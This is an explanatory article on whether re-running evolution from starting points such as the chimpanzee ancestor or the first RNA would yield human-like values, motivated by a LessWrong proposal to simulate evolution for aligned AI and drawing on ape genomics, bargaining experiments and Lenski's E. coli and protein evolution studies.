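# Whether Evolution from Different Starting Points Would Produce Human-like Values

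## What re-running evolution means and why the question was asked

Re-running evolution means starting it again from a chosen earlier state of life, in the world or in a computer simulation, where chance events may turn out differently. Biologists have long argued over whether animals like those alive now, including humans, would evolve again. A narrower question is whether the resulting creatures would love their children, keep promises and care about the suffering of strangers, or would want things that humans find empty or repellent. Nobody can run the experiment at full scale, so the evidence has to come from small laboratory populations and from living animals whose ancestors split from the human line at different times.

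### The proposal and the reply

The question about values arose in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want. Thomas Kwa's essay *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on March 28, 2022, proposed a fallback in case alignment turns out to be intractable. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work.

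Kwa reasoned that nobody knows how to write human values into a machine, but human evolution and cultural history certainly produced minds that hold them. With unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of that history, programmers could copy it exactly and get simulated humans. If their knowledge were imperfect, they would get intelligent aliens instead, an idea Kwa credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Since people have neither unlimited computing power nor perfect knowledge, Kwa suggested finding the "values-important" features of human evolution, those without which the resulting values would be markedly worse by human standards, and building a cheaper training procedure around them. Candidates included pair-bonding and the ability to learn what others think by questioning them. The simulated creatures would then grow into a superintelligent successor to humanity,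 perhaps after some selective breeding. Kwa had spent about 25 hours on the idea and gave it less than a 20% chance of being a good one, partly because its cost meant it probably couldn't compete with ordinary AI training.

The plan's biological premise outlived the plan itself. Kwa reported hearing people at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group) guess that an AI aligned with elephants, or with aliens from a human-like environment, might be perhaps half as good as one aligned with humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. This is a second-hand report of a guess, with no calculation behind it. Kwa took the guess seriously because the process that produced human values might be less fragile than a list of them. Dropping a single item from the list, such as novelty, could ruin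 most of the value of the future, but the process might survive small changes and still produce similar values. Kwa thought it quite possible that fewer than 100 features of human evolution would be enough to recover half the value. Kwa also recognized that if human values depend on a great many incidental steps that no one can identify, the guess about elephants is wrong and the plan fails.

A commenter on Kwa's post wrote that re-running evolution from chimpanzees may well produce creatures with "fairly similar values", but that from the first RNA "getting near human values is hard". RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA, and many researchers suspect that the earliest self-copying molecules were made of it. The commenter gave no argument for either estimate, but shared history could support both. According to an article in the science magazine Nautilus, humans and chimpanzees share all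 their history up to the point where their lineages split, including some 150 million years as mammals and a few billion as single cells. A re-run from chimpanzees would start with maternal care, play, fear, friendship and rank already in place, while a re-run from RNA would have to produce cells, nerves and parents before any creature could care about anything.

Another commenter on the same post took nearly the opposite view, suggesting that most human values may emerge wherever agents meet repeatedly and both sides can gain. Recovering basic cooperation should then take far less than a simulation of evolution. The commenter made exceptions for the sense of beauty and for respect toward weaker creatures, which ordinary games of cooperation would not obviously produce. If this is right, the kind of society the creatures live in matters more than their ancestry, and evolution from a distant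 starting point might still produce part of human morality. The two replies make different predictions about animals, so biology can help to choose between them.

### Terms

Suppose a biologist could take the lizards that lived on one Caribbean island a million years ago and let them evolve again. Those lizards are the *starting point*, the population (or, at the beginning of life, the replicator) from which the *re-run* begins. If the biologist did this ten times, the ten outcomes would differ. A mutation for longer toes might appear in one re-run and never in another, or a hurricane might drown the only lizards that carried it. Here, *chance* refers to these differences between re-runs from the same starting point.

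*Contingency* is the dependence of the outcome on the starting point or on earlier events. If the biologist added ten re-runs founded by frogs, and the frog islands consistently ended up unlike the lizard islands, that difference would be due to contingency. Chance can be large while contingency is small, and the reverse. Where chance is large, no starting point guarantees much, since even a perfect copy of the human ancestor would produce human-like values only some of the time. Where contingency is large and chance is small, a good starting point helps a great deal, and a bad one will fail in the same way every time.

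*Convergence* is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. The biologist Jonathan Losos gives dolphins and sharks as an example in The World's *What aye aye and woodpecker can tell us about how evolution works* (2017). Dolphins are mammals and sharks are fish, but both have a streamlined body, a powerful tail, flippers for steering and a fin for stability, because swimming fast favoured that shape. The pair also illustrates contingency, because their different ancestries led them to swim differently. A shark moves its tail from side to side, as fish generally do, while a dolphin moves its tail up and down because it descends from land mammals whose spines flexed that way when they ran. Dolphins also have to surface for air because of that ancestry.

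Convergence can also recur within a smaller group. According to the University of Cambridge, Simon Conway Morris counts sabre-teeth as convergent and thinks Asia's clouded leopard has features that might one day lead to another sabre-toothed cat, although the species seems likely to die out first. The platypus has no counterpart, as the title of Nautilus' *Why Hasn’t Evolution Made Another Platypus?* (2017) implies. But a single occurrence is weak evidence of contingency, because it may mean either that the animal needed an unlikely history or only that few places suit its way of life. The same difficulty applies to any trait that only humans have. Conway Morris and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould drew opposite conclusions about whether convergence or contingency dominates the history of life.

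The *last common ancestor* of two lineages is the most recent population from which both descend. For lions and tigers, it was a population of big cats that were neither lions nor tigers. A *self-replicator* is a molecule or program that causes copies of itself to be made, with errors that the copies pass on. The RNA genome of an influenza virus is an example, though it depends on a host cell for most of the machinery. Evolution needs these heritable errors because without them every copy would be the same, and there would be no differences for selection to act on.

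The idea of a re-run leaves open whether the outside world varies. A simulator could keep the same ice ages and the same asteroid 66 million years ago and vary only mutations and matings, or it could vary the climate and the asteroid too. The second kind of re-run makes human-like outcomes less likely, since mammals might never get the opportunity that the loss of the large dinosaurs gave them. For starting points within the last few million years, the asteroid no longer matters, but the climate still does.

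### Starting points and their dates

The best current dates for the apes come from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025). The team sequenced the chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, two orangutan species and the siamang, a gibbon, including most of the repetitive stretches that earlier projects had left out. They estimate that humans and chimpanzees split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, within the range of 4 to 7 million that popular accounts gave a decade earlier. This narrower range still depends on the mutation rate and generation length that geneticists assume when they convert differences between genomes into years, and an error in either moves every date. The team also could use only the segments they could align reliably; between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align or did not match one to one.

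Their results also show that a starting point is a population too varied for one animal to represent. They estimate that the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos had a large effective size, about 198,000. Effective size is the number of individuals in an idealised, randomly mating population that would carry the same genetic variety. So much variety passed down through successive splits that, across an average of 39.5% of the non-sex chromosomes, the family tree of the genes can differ from that of the species. In those segments, a human may be closer to a gorilla than to a chimpanzee. If a re-run began with a few dozen of those ancestral apes, chance would determine which part of the population's variety it started with.

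The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, from which all living cells descend, is at the far end of the scale. Moody and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, date it to about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). They compared genes that had already duplicated before LUCA lived. Its descendants inherited both copies, so each later branching appears twice in the gene tree, and a fossil that dates the branching constrains both places. The organism they reconstruct had a genome of at least 2.5 million bases that coded for about 2,600 proteins, comparable to a modern bacterium. They also infer that it had an early immune system and lived among other microbes.

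The first replicators are older than LUCA by an unknown margin. Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, describe LUCA as one of the earliest stages that can be studied with standard phylogenetic methods, which compare descendants. *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life* places a long evolutionary history before LUCA, in which the machinery for copying genes and translating them into proteins was still taking shape, possibly based on RNA. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, notes that no record remains of the environmental conditions in which life emerged. The Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, so on Moody and colleagues' dates, at most about 450 million years passed between the first replicator and LUCA. Someone who proposes to re-run evolution "from the first RNA" is therefore choosing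 a starting point whose date and chemistry are unknown.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Basis and main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Early *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Round figure; depends on which fossil skulls count as *sapiens* |
| Ancestor shared with Neanderthals | 500,000–800,000 years ago | Round figure; later interbreeding blurs the split |
| Ancestor shared with chimpanzees and bonobos | 5.5–6.3 million years ago | Yoo and colleagues; depends on the assumed mutation rate |
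| Ancestor shared with gorillas | 10.6–10.9 million years ago | Yoo and colleagues; same assumption |
| Ancestor shared with orangutans | 18.2–19.6 million years ago | Yoo and colleagues; same assumption |
| Ancestor shared with Old World monkeys | 25–30 million years ago | Round figure; few fossils near the split |
| Early placental mammals | 66–100 million years ago | Round figure; genetic dates run older than the undisputed fossils |
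| Ancestor shared with birds | 320 million years ago | Round figure; rests on the oldest fossils of the two lines |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 billion years ago (4.09–4.33) | Moody and colleagues; few microbial fossils to calibrate against |
| First replicators | Before 4.2 billion years ago | No direct date |

The dates are rounded, commonly used figures, accurate enough only to put the starting points in order. Every row is a direct ancestor of living humans, so elephants and crows have no row. They are relevant through the ancestors they share with humans, an early placental mammal for elephants and the ancestor of mammals and birds for crows. The starting points are very unevenly spaced. LUCA lived roughly 700 times as long ago as the human–chimpanzee ancestor, so nearly the whole history of life lies between the two ends of the commenter's scale. Years are also a poor measure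 of how far values have moved, because a lineage can change little in ten million years and a good deal in one million.

### Chimpanzees as a starting point

Living chimpanzees are cousins of humans, not ancestors, so "starting from chimpanzees" can mean either of two re-runs. One begins with the common ancestor of both species, a population that lived about six million years ago. The other begins with today's chimpanzees, which have had six million years of their own evolution since then. Measured along the branches of the family tree, the first starting point is about 6 million years from modern humans. The second is about 12 million years away, because the path runs back to the common ancestor and then forward to humans.

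Genomes show that chimpanzees have kept evolving since their line split from the human one, but popular writing often confuses them with the ancestor they share with humans. Live Science's *Why haven't all primates evolved into humans?* refers to the divergence of human ancestors from "ancestral chimps", which suggests that chimpanzees stayed the same while one branch of their family became human. Among the ape species they studied, Yoo and colleagues found 143 candidate regions where a favoured gene variant appears to have swept through a population, and another 86 where it had spread part of the way. Chimpanzees and bonobos have also diverged from each other since their shared line split from the human one. *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution* lists more than 5,569 fixed structural variants, which are large-scale DNA differences between the two species.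 Where they differ, at most one could have kept the ancestor's form, and in many cases neither may have.

There is also no reason to expect today's chimpanzees to evolve toward a human-like form if left alone for another six million years. In the same Live Science article, the palaeoanthropologist Briana Pobiner remarks that evolutionary success takes only survival and reproduction, and chimpanzees already manage both without writing or law. They might even have to lose some of their present traits before they could evolve in a human-like direction. The ancestral population has the advantage over living chimpanzees of having led to humans at least once. For building a simulation, though, chimpanzees would have some advantage, because researchers can observe, test and sequence them but have to infer what the ancestor was like.

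## Deciding what would count as human-like values

People could disagree about whether a re-run of evolution had produced human-like values, because the term can mean several things. The loosest standard is similar social behaviour: the creatures share food, care for their young, keep agreements and punish cheats. A stricter standard is that they do these things for roughly the same reasons as humans. The strictest is that humans who had learned more and reflected for a long time would endorse the future the creatures build. Creatures can behave like humans for different reasons, and even if their reasons are similar, they can still build a future that no human would want.

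### Similar behaviour

Human behaviour varies, so a test of whether behaviour is human-like has to allow for that variation. In *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) measured how much people vary in one behaviour, dividing money between strangers. Twelve field researchers ran bargaining games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders, slash-and-burn gardeners and small farmers. Earlier experimenters had recruited almost only university students, so their results might not have applied to people in general.

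People in all fifteen societies played the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum worth at least a day's local wages and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; otherwise, neither gets anything. The players don't know who their partner is, and they play only once. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the proposer would make the smallest possible offer and the responder would accept it, preferring a little to nothing.

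The researchers ran the game with 564 pairs, and the smallest possible offer was not common in any society. Mean offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. Students' mean offers are usually 40 to 45%. Refusal rates also varied. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, though nearly half were for 30% or less. Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 24% of all offers, including 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half.

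Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where cooperation brought greater benefits in everyday life, while a person's own age, sex or wealth did not reliably predict how they played. So even if evolution ran again and produced exactly the human genome, the creatures' offers might fall anywhere in this range, depending on how they made their living. A test that required them to behave like American students would exclude the Machiguenga, who are human. A sensible test would accept the whole human range. However, splitting a day's wages with a stranger is a small part of social life, and people may differ more or less than this in how they treat children or enemies.

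### Similar motives

A generous offer doesn't show whether the proposer wanted a fair split or feared that the responder would refuse. Two groups of Sangu in Tanzania made almost the same average offer, 41% among farmers and 42% among herders. Henrich and colleagues worked out which offer would have earned proposers the most money, given how often responders in each group refused. The farmers, who refused 5 of 20 offers, offered about that amount. The herders, who refused only 1 of 20, offered more. Self-interest could explain the farmers' offers, but the herders seem to have had some further motive.

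With 20 pairs in each group, the contrast is uncertain, and so is the herders' motive. Proposers could not see how often responders refused, and the researchers found that enough pessimism about refusals would explain the high offers of the herders and several other groups. The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the responder has to take whatever the proposer gives. The Orma, Hadza and Tsimane still gave away 31%, 20% and 32% on average, which was 70%, 60% and 86% of their mean offers in the ultimatum game. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain only part of their ultimatum game offers. Some players may have worried about the experimenter's opinion, since the experimenter knew who they were.

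The same method would work on animals or simulated creatures, by removing the penalty or reward and seeing whether the behaviour continues. For Kwa's plan, whether it continues matters more than the behaviour itself, because the simulated creatures would eventually become a superintelligence. A species that shared only because its neighbours could punish it would have no reason to keep sharing once nobody could punish it.

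### A future that humans would endorse

Motives similar to human ones might still lead to outcomes humans would regret, so the strictest test is whether the motives lead to outcomes humans would want on reflection. This requires an account of what humans would want on reflection, and Kwa used coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A without knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to character and morals. Humanity's CEV is what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had the characters they aspire to, and had matured together for longer.

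Extrapolation can be unreliable in several ways. A person's future wishes may depend on events that nobody can predict, which Yudkowsky calls spread. They may contradict one another, which he calls muddle. They may also be so different from the person's present wishes that the person could not understand them even with an explanation. CEV therefore acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. It also gives more weight to stronger wishes, so a firm preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one among 60%.

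*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* criticises the extrapolation as rather loosely defined, and Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions might lead to different end points. So two researchers could apply the test correctly to the same creatures and reach different conclusions.

People who share a culture can also disagree about what they would endorse. A commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of whether simulated human minds matter morally. If society decides they do, humanity could move into an endless virtual paradise, which someone who disagrees would regard as human extinction followed by a universe full of worthless computers. If society decides they don't, people may simulate whatever they like, and most human minds might live miserably as characters in violent video games. The commenter expected to find both positions among the readers of a single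 forum. Unless reflection settles the dispute, some humans fail the reflection test by the standards of other humans, and no re-run of evolution could satisfy everyone.

Kwa's standard of values half as good as human CEV can be defined with a bet. A future is half as good if people who had reflected would be indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin for either the CEV future or an empty universe. Another commenter doubted that a re-run of evolution could meet any but a very low standard, and compared the likely result to a violent-tempered human who had grown up on an alien planet.

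*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a mind that would pass the motive test almost completely and fail this one. It has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

### Whom the creatures would care about

Values can have the same form but different objects. Two mothers may love their children equally, for example, while each cares most about her own. If evolution were run again, the resulting creatures might likewise have friendship, loyalty and a sense of fairness just like those of humans, but direct them all toward their own kind. A participant in another forum discussion wrote that repeating the human process with some other creature would presumably produce creatures that care about each other, and that humans could at best hope to become their pets.

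How much this matters depends on the purpose of the re-run. Kwa wanted a successor that would do something worthwhile with the future, and the form of the values may be enough for that. Anyone who wants people alive today to fare well also needs the creatures to care about humans. Impartial concern, meaning care for others regardless of kinship, group or expected return, would serve both purposes, because it would extend to humans even if the creatures had never met one. Humans have only some of this concern, so creatures with the same values as humans might treat humans as humans have treated other animals.

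### Whether the process would produce the same values again

Yudkowsky uses boredom to argue more generally that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He also imagines a mind that seeks the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. Another mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't certain that this last kind of mind is possible. He claims that more than one human value would be fatal to leave out, but not that all of them would be.

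Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent creature need not dislike repetition. A creature that never tried anything new would miss better options, but this gives it reason to explore only as much as is useful. After that, he argues, most efficient agents would repeat the best option they had found. Humans go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which he attributes to the particular course of their evolution.

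Kwa hoped that the process that produced human values would withstand changes better than the finished list of values, and novelty shows how it could. If a programmer deletes novelty from a mind's finished goals, the mind will not want it back, but if its ancestors' environment had lacked one condition, others might still have favoured a liking for novelty. Kwa and Yudkowsky could both be right, since Kwa considers changes to the causes of values and Yudkowsky considers changes to the values themselves. It also matters whether the change adds something or removes it. *On the fragility of values* argues that a world run by a mind that maximised human values together with some other goal would still be good, provided that giving up a little of the human part does little harm. In that case, creatures that evolved in a re-run with every human value and some strange extra tastes would be less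 worrying than creatures with one value missing.

To find out whether the process is robust, researchers would have to vary it and see what happens to the values. One participant in the forum discussion suggested running a small simulated world twice and measuring how much the inhabitants of the first run approved of the second, but doubted that current models would produce a meaningful result. Researchers can also check indirectly by comparing living animals. For example, if affection between partners depends on pair-bonding, it should be missing from lineages that never formed pairs. A motive found in many lineages with different histories can probably evolve in several ways, so ruling out one of them would make little difference.

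The same discussion included the most direct argument about repeating the process. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet people use contraception, and few make having descendants their overriding goal. In this sense, human values are a by-product of selection. One participant pointed out that no other process is known to have produced human values, and proposed studying how to create a similar by-product on purpose. Another replied that a gun that has fired one bullet can presumably fire a second, but nobody should expect the second to hit the first. In the same way, repeating the process should not be expected to produce human values again. Many different sets of values might have served human ancestors equally well, and even led to similar behaviour, but maximising each set would lead to a very different future. Small early differences would also grow, because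 creatures build much of the world in which their children learn.

The defenders of the proposal agreed that most of evolution's shots would miss. Their narrower claim was that a person's inborn reward system turns experience into values during one lifetime in a fairly robust way. A person born with the usual responses to spiders and small furry animals swapped would still get along with other people, and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with rabbits and another with spiders. The two sides were therefore describing different re-runs. A re-run from early *Homo sapiens* keeps the human reward system, at least at first, and mainly repeats the learning. A re-run from a distant ancestor has to evolve the reward system again, so the comparison with the gun applies in full.

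### Putting the question into numbers

The chance of success from a given starting point is easier to think about in parts. Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B:

P(human-like values | start) = P(intelligence | start) × P(similar social motives | intelligence, start) × P(endorsable values | intelligence, similar motives, start)

The formula counts only creatures that pass both the motive test and the reflection test. Creatures with quite different motives might also build a future that humans would endorse, so the chance of a good future may be higher than the formula gives.

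Invented figures show how much depends on the first factor, the chance of producing intelligence. If a start from an ape has a 0.1 chance of producing intelligence, a 0.6 chance of similar motives after that and a 0.5 chance of endorsable values after both, its overall chance of success is 0.03. If the corresponding figures for a start from RNA are 0.001, 0.1 and 0.2, its overall chance is 0.00002, and the ape start is 1,500 times as likely to succeed. Without the first factor, the chances are 0.3 and 0.02, and the ape start is only 15 times as likely to succeed, because most of the original difference came from intelligence rather than values.

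The first factor drops out if the question assumes intelligent creatures, or if a simulator can keep re-running evolution and discard every run without them. It has to stay if there is only one attempt, or if each attempt takes too much computation to repeat freely. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that simulating a billion years of the world's nervous systems in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10<sup>16</sup>. They thought that shortcuts could save many orders of magnitude but had no good way to estimate how many. Even when the first factor drops out, intelligence still affects the second, because the lineages that become intelligent may be unusually social. An average over all animals would then underestimate their chance of similar motives.

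The motives and values depend in turn on features of the creatures' history. Kwa guesses that there may be fewer than 100 such features. A designer could build them in, but in a re-run of evolution they would have to evolve again, so the result would depend on how many are necessary and whether they tend to occur together. The following table assumes 100 features, all equally likely to recur. Its figures are illustrative, not measured.

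| What success requires | Each recurs with probability 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, each independent of the rest | 0.37 | 0.00003 | Practically zero |
| All 100, in ten independent bundles of ten that recur together | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Any 80 of the 100, each independent of the rest | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.02 |

If every feature is necessary and independent, even a 90% chance of each one recurring is far too low. Redundancy removes most of the problem, but only if each feature is likely enough to recur. When any 80 features are enough, success is nearly certain if each has a 90% chance of recurring and very unlikely if each has a 70% chance. When every feature is necessary, it helps if features occur in bundles, as real ones probably do. For example, a long childhood is hardly possible without parental care.

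A closer starting point helps because some features are already present. If an ape begins with 60 of the 100 features and keeps them, only 40 have to evolve. If all 100 are necessary and each missing feature has a 0.9 chance of evolving, the ape's chance of success is about 0.015, more than 500 times that of a start with none. If any 80 features are enough, the distant start succeeds almost every time, and the ape's advantage nearly disappears. People who agree on every fact about apes could therefore still disagree about how much a close starting point helps.

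### What a single success can show

Humanity evolved only once, so we can't reliably estimate these probabilities by counting how often evolution has produced human-like values. In an ordinary experiment, a single success is some evidence that success isn't extremely rare. If a drug cures the first patient who takes it, its cure rate is probably higher than one in a million. Human evolution provides less evidence than that, because only a lineage that succeeded can observe the result.

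Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it takes so much luck that only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces it. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence. Some hold that a person's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily even before the fossil record is considered. Others reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who exist, and for them the details of the fossil record matter. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that on this second approach the record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, though extreme difficulty remains possible.

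Any species that asks whether evolution would produce values like its own already has one case in which it did. Intelligence doesn't require kindness, so a species of solitary hoarders might also ask whether a re-run of evolution would produce its values again. The billions of people who have grown up in different circumstances are better evidence about how learning shapes values, but they all share the ancestry that a re-run would vary.

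Evidence from other animals avoids some of this difficulty, because humans would exist to study crows whether or not crows had become clever. Shulman, in slides on the same problem, notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became intelligent after descending from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm, and sees three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems, there may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and that of a human, or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, so that all its descendants benefited from the same luck. Comparisons of social motives face the same limitation. If crows and apes both comfort a distressed companion, they may have evolved the habit separately, but they did so with nervous systems inherited from the same ancestor, and a re-run of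 evolution from before that ancestor might not produce such nervous systems.

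## Measuring how much the starting point matters

Stephen Jay Gould made the idea of re-running evolution famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989), where he compared the history of life to a tape that could be rewound and replayed. He doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again," even after a million replays. Simon Conway Morris took the opposite view because convergence is so common, arguing that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." Blount, Lenski and Losos quote both men in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) and review the experiments that biologists have done since.

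In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), Conway Morris points out that bacteria and archaea, two ancient and very distantly related groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating motor that drives the tail they swim with. Gould's supporters can answer with animals that evolved only once, such as elephants, octopuses and the human lineage. Neither kind of example settles how repeatable evolution is. Blount, Lenski and Losos explain that several groups of predators evolved sabre-teeth, but nobody knows how many others lived in the same conditions without evolving them.

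In his thought experiment, Gould sometimes imagined restarting the tape from identical conditions, which would reveal the effect of chance, and sometimes imagined a slight change at the start, which would reveal contingency. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (Xie, Pu and colleagues, 2021) explains why an experiment needs several re-runs from each of several starting points to tell these apart. With only one re-run from each starting point, any difference between the outcomes could be due to either chance or contingency. If all the re-runs share one starting point, they can't show what would have happened from a different one.

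### One innovation in twelve populations

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the cells multiply until they run out of glucose. The bacteria reproduce without sex and the populations never mix, so mutation is the only source of new variety. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later thaw and let evolve again.

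The liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and for some 31,000 generations, or about 15 years, none of the populations did. Then cells in one population began to use it, and their descendants became so good at it that the population grew several-fold. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) examines why this took so long and happened only once. Citrate use may have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have needed earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated.

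The team used the frozen samples to test these explanations. If one rare mutation was enough, re-runs from early and late samples should succeed equally often. The team thawed cells from 16 points in the population's history and re-ran evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in re-runs that began with cells from generation 20,000 or later, and even then it was rare. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that the ability did not evolve in any of 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or in any of 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations.

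At least one enabling mutation had therefore probably arisen by generation 20,000. By then the population had split into three branches. Cells from all three could evolve citrate use, but those from the branch where it had originally evolved did so more often, which suggests that a further enabling mutation had occurred in that branch. The ancestor may still have been capable of the change, because finding no successes among 8.4 trillion cells is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 in 10 trillion. Even at that rate, a large enough population would eventually produce a cell that could use citrate.

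*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) examined what had hindered the evolution of citrate use. The mutation that started citrate use had duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The team inserted an imitation of this change into the ancestor and into later strains. It may have raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, though the evidence for any benefit was weak. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and lowered fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11. In the strain where citrate use had evolved, it raised fitness by about 2%.

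So the ancestor had a slight chance of evolving the ability to use citrate, many of its descendants lost that chance, and a few regained it. Competition also prevented the ability from evolving early on, because mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading so quickly that a cell with a 1% advantage from citrate would have been outcompeted before its descendants could improve. Adaptation later slowed, which gave the first citrate users time to acquire the mutations that made the ability valuable. A starting point nearer in time to an outcome therefore doesn't always make that outcome more likely, because a lineage can adapt in ways that make it harder to reach. This is another reason to distinguish living chimpanzees from the ancestor they share with humans.

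The citrate case is a single event, and what it shows depends on how strongly selection favours the trait. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) notes that no other population in the experiment acquired the ability over another 20 years. Outside the experiment, however, researchers have obtained more citrate-using mutants by selecting for that ability intensely and over a long period. An outcome that looks nearly unrepeatable under ordinary conditions may become attainable when survival depends on it.

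History may also affect when something evolves more than whether it does. Blount describes a study by Dick and colleagues of bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies. Two features, a protective shield and a water-filled sac beneath it, could evolve only after a certain kind of spine had evolved. They first appeared 22 million and 33 million years after the spine, but then evolved several times independently. If human-like values depend on earlier steps in the same way, a re-run of evolution might not produce them within six million years but could still produce them within sixty million.

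Apart from citrate use, the twelve populations evolved in much the same direction. All of them grew faster, had larger cells and were much fitter in the laboratory's liquid than their ancestor. Mutations spread in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. A related experiment by Travisano and colleagues, which Blount, Lenski and Losos describe, tested whether populations with different histories would converge. The researchers took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each and fed them maltose, a different sugar. The clones differed widely in how well they first grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were similarly fit, so the effect of their different starting points on growth had largely disappeared.

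### One function, different mutations

The populations in the maltose experiment had been separate for only 2,000 generations. Xie and colleagues worked with proteins instead of whole organisms, which let them use starting points separated by hundreds of millions of years. They studied the BCL-2 family, which helps control when animal cells destroy themselves. These proteins act by binding to others, including two called BID and NOXA. The human family member MCL-1 binds both, but human BCL-2 itself binds only BID.

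The team compared the proteins of living animals to infer the sequences of ancestral proteins, then made those proteins in the laboratory. The common ancestor of MCL-1 and BCL-2, which existed before the last common ancestor of all animals, bound both BID and NOXA. The BCL-2 branch later lost the ability to bind NOXA. The experiment repeated this loss from three starting points and reversed it from three others. Human MCL-1 and two ancestral proteins initially bound both partners and had to stop binding NOXA. Human BCL-2 and two of its ancestors initially bound only BID and had to start binding NOXA.

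To apply selection, the researchers put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria. The virus could make infectious offspring only if its protein bound the right partner and, in some runs, avoided the wrong one. The researchers re-ran evolution four times from each of the six starting proteins, and each re-run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

All 24 re-runs produced the required binding, but mostly through different mutations. In total, 100 new amino acids (the units that make up a protein) became reasonably common in at least one re-run. Of these, 73 appeared in only one re-run, and only four arose repeatedly from more than one starting point. Two re-runs from the same starting protein differed, on average, in 78% of the changes they had acquired. For two re-runs with the same goal but different starting proteins, the average was 92%. Much of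 the unpredictability was therefore due to chance, since even re-runs with an identical start acquired mostly different mutations.

The percentages don't separate the two causes neatly, so the team also compared genetic variance, which here means the probability that two randomly chosen copies of the protein differ at a given variable position. They calculated it within one re-run (V<sub>r</sub>), across re-runs from the same start (V<sub>g</sub>) and across re-runs from different starts (V<sub>t</sub>). The effects of chance and contingency are then ratios:

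- effect of chance = V<sub>g</sub> / V<sub>r</sub>, which averaged about 1.3
- effect of contingency = V<sub>t</sub> / V<sub>g</sub>, which averaged about 1.8
- combined effect = V<sub>t</sub> / V<sub>r</sub>, which averaged about 2.4

Suppose two copies from the same re-run differ at a position 20% of the time. Including other re-runs from the same starting protein would raise the figure to 26%, and also including re-runs from a different protein would raise it to about 47%. The effects of chance (differences between re-runs) and contingency (differences between starting proteins) multiply, so chance makes contingency harder to predict.

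At least in these proteins, the effect of contingency on which mutations evolved grew steadily with phylogenetic distance, the amount of evolutionary change separating the starting proteins. The effect of chance stayed about the same. Between the two human proteins, whose common ancestor lived near the origin of animals, contingency roughly doubled the variance, an increase three times as large as the one due to chance.

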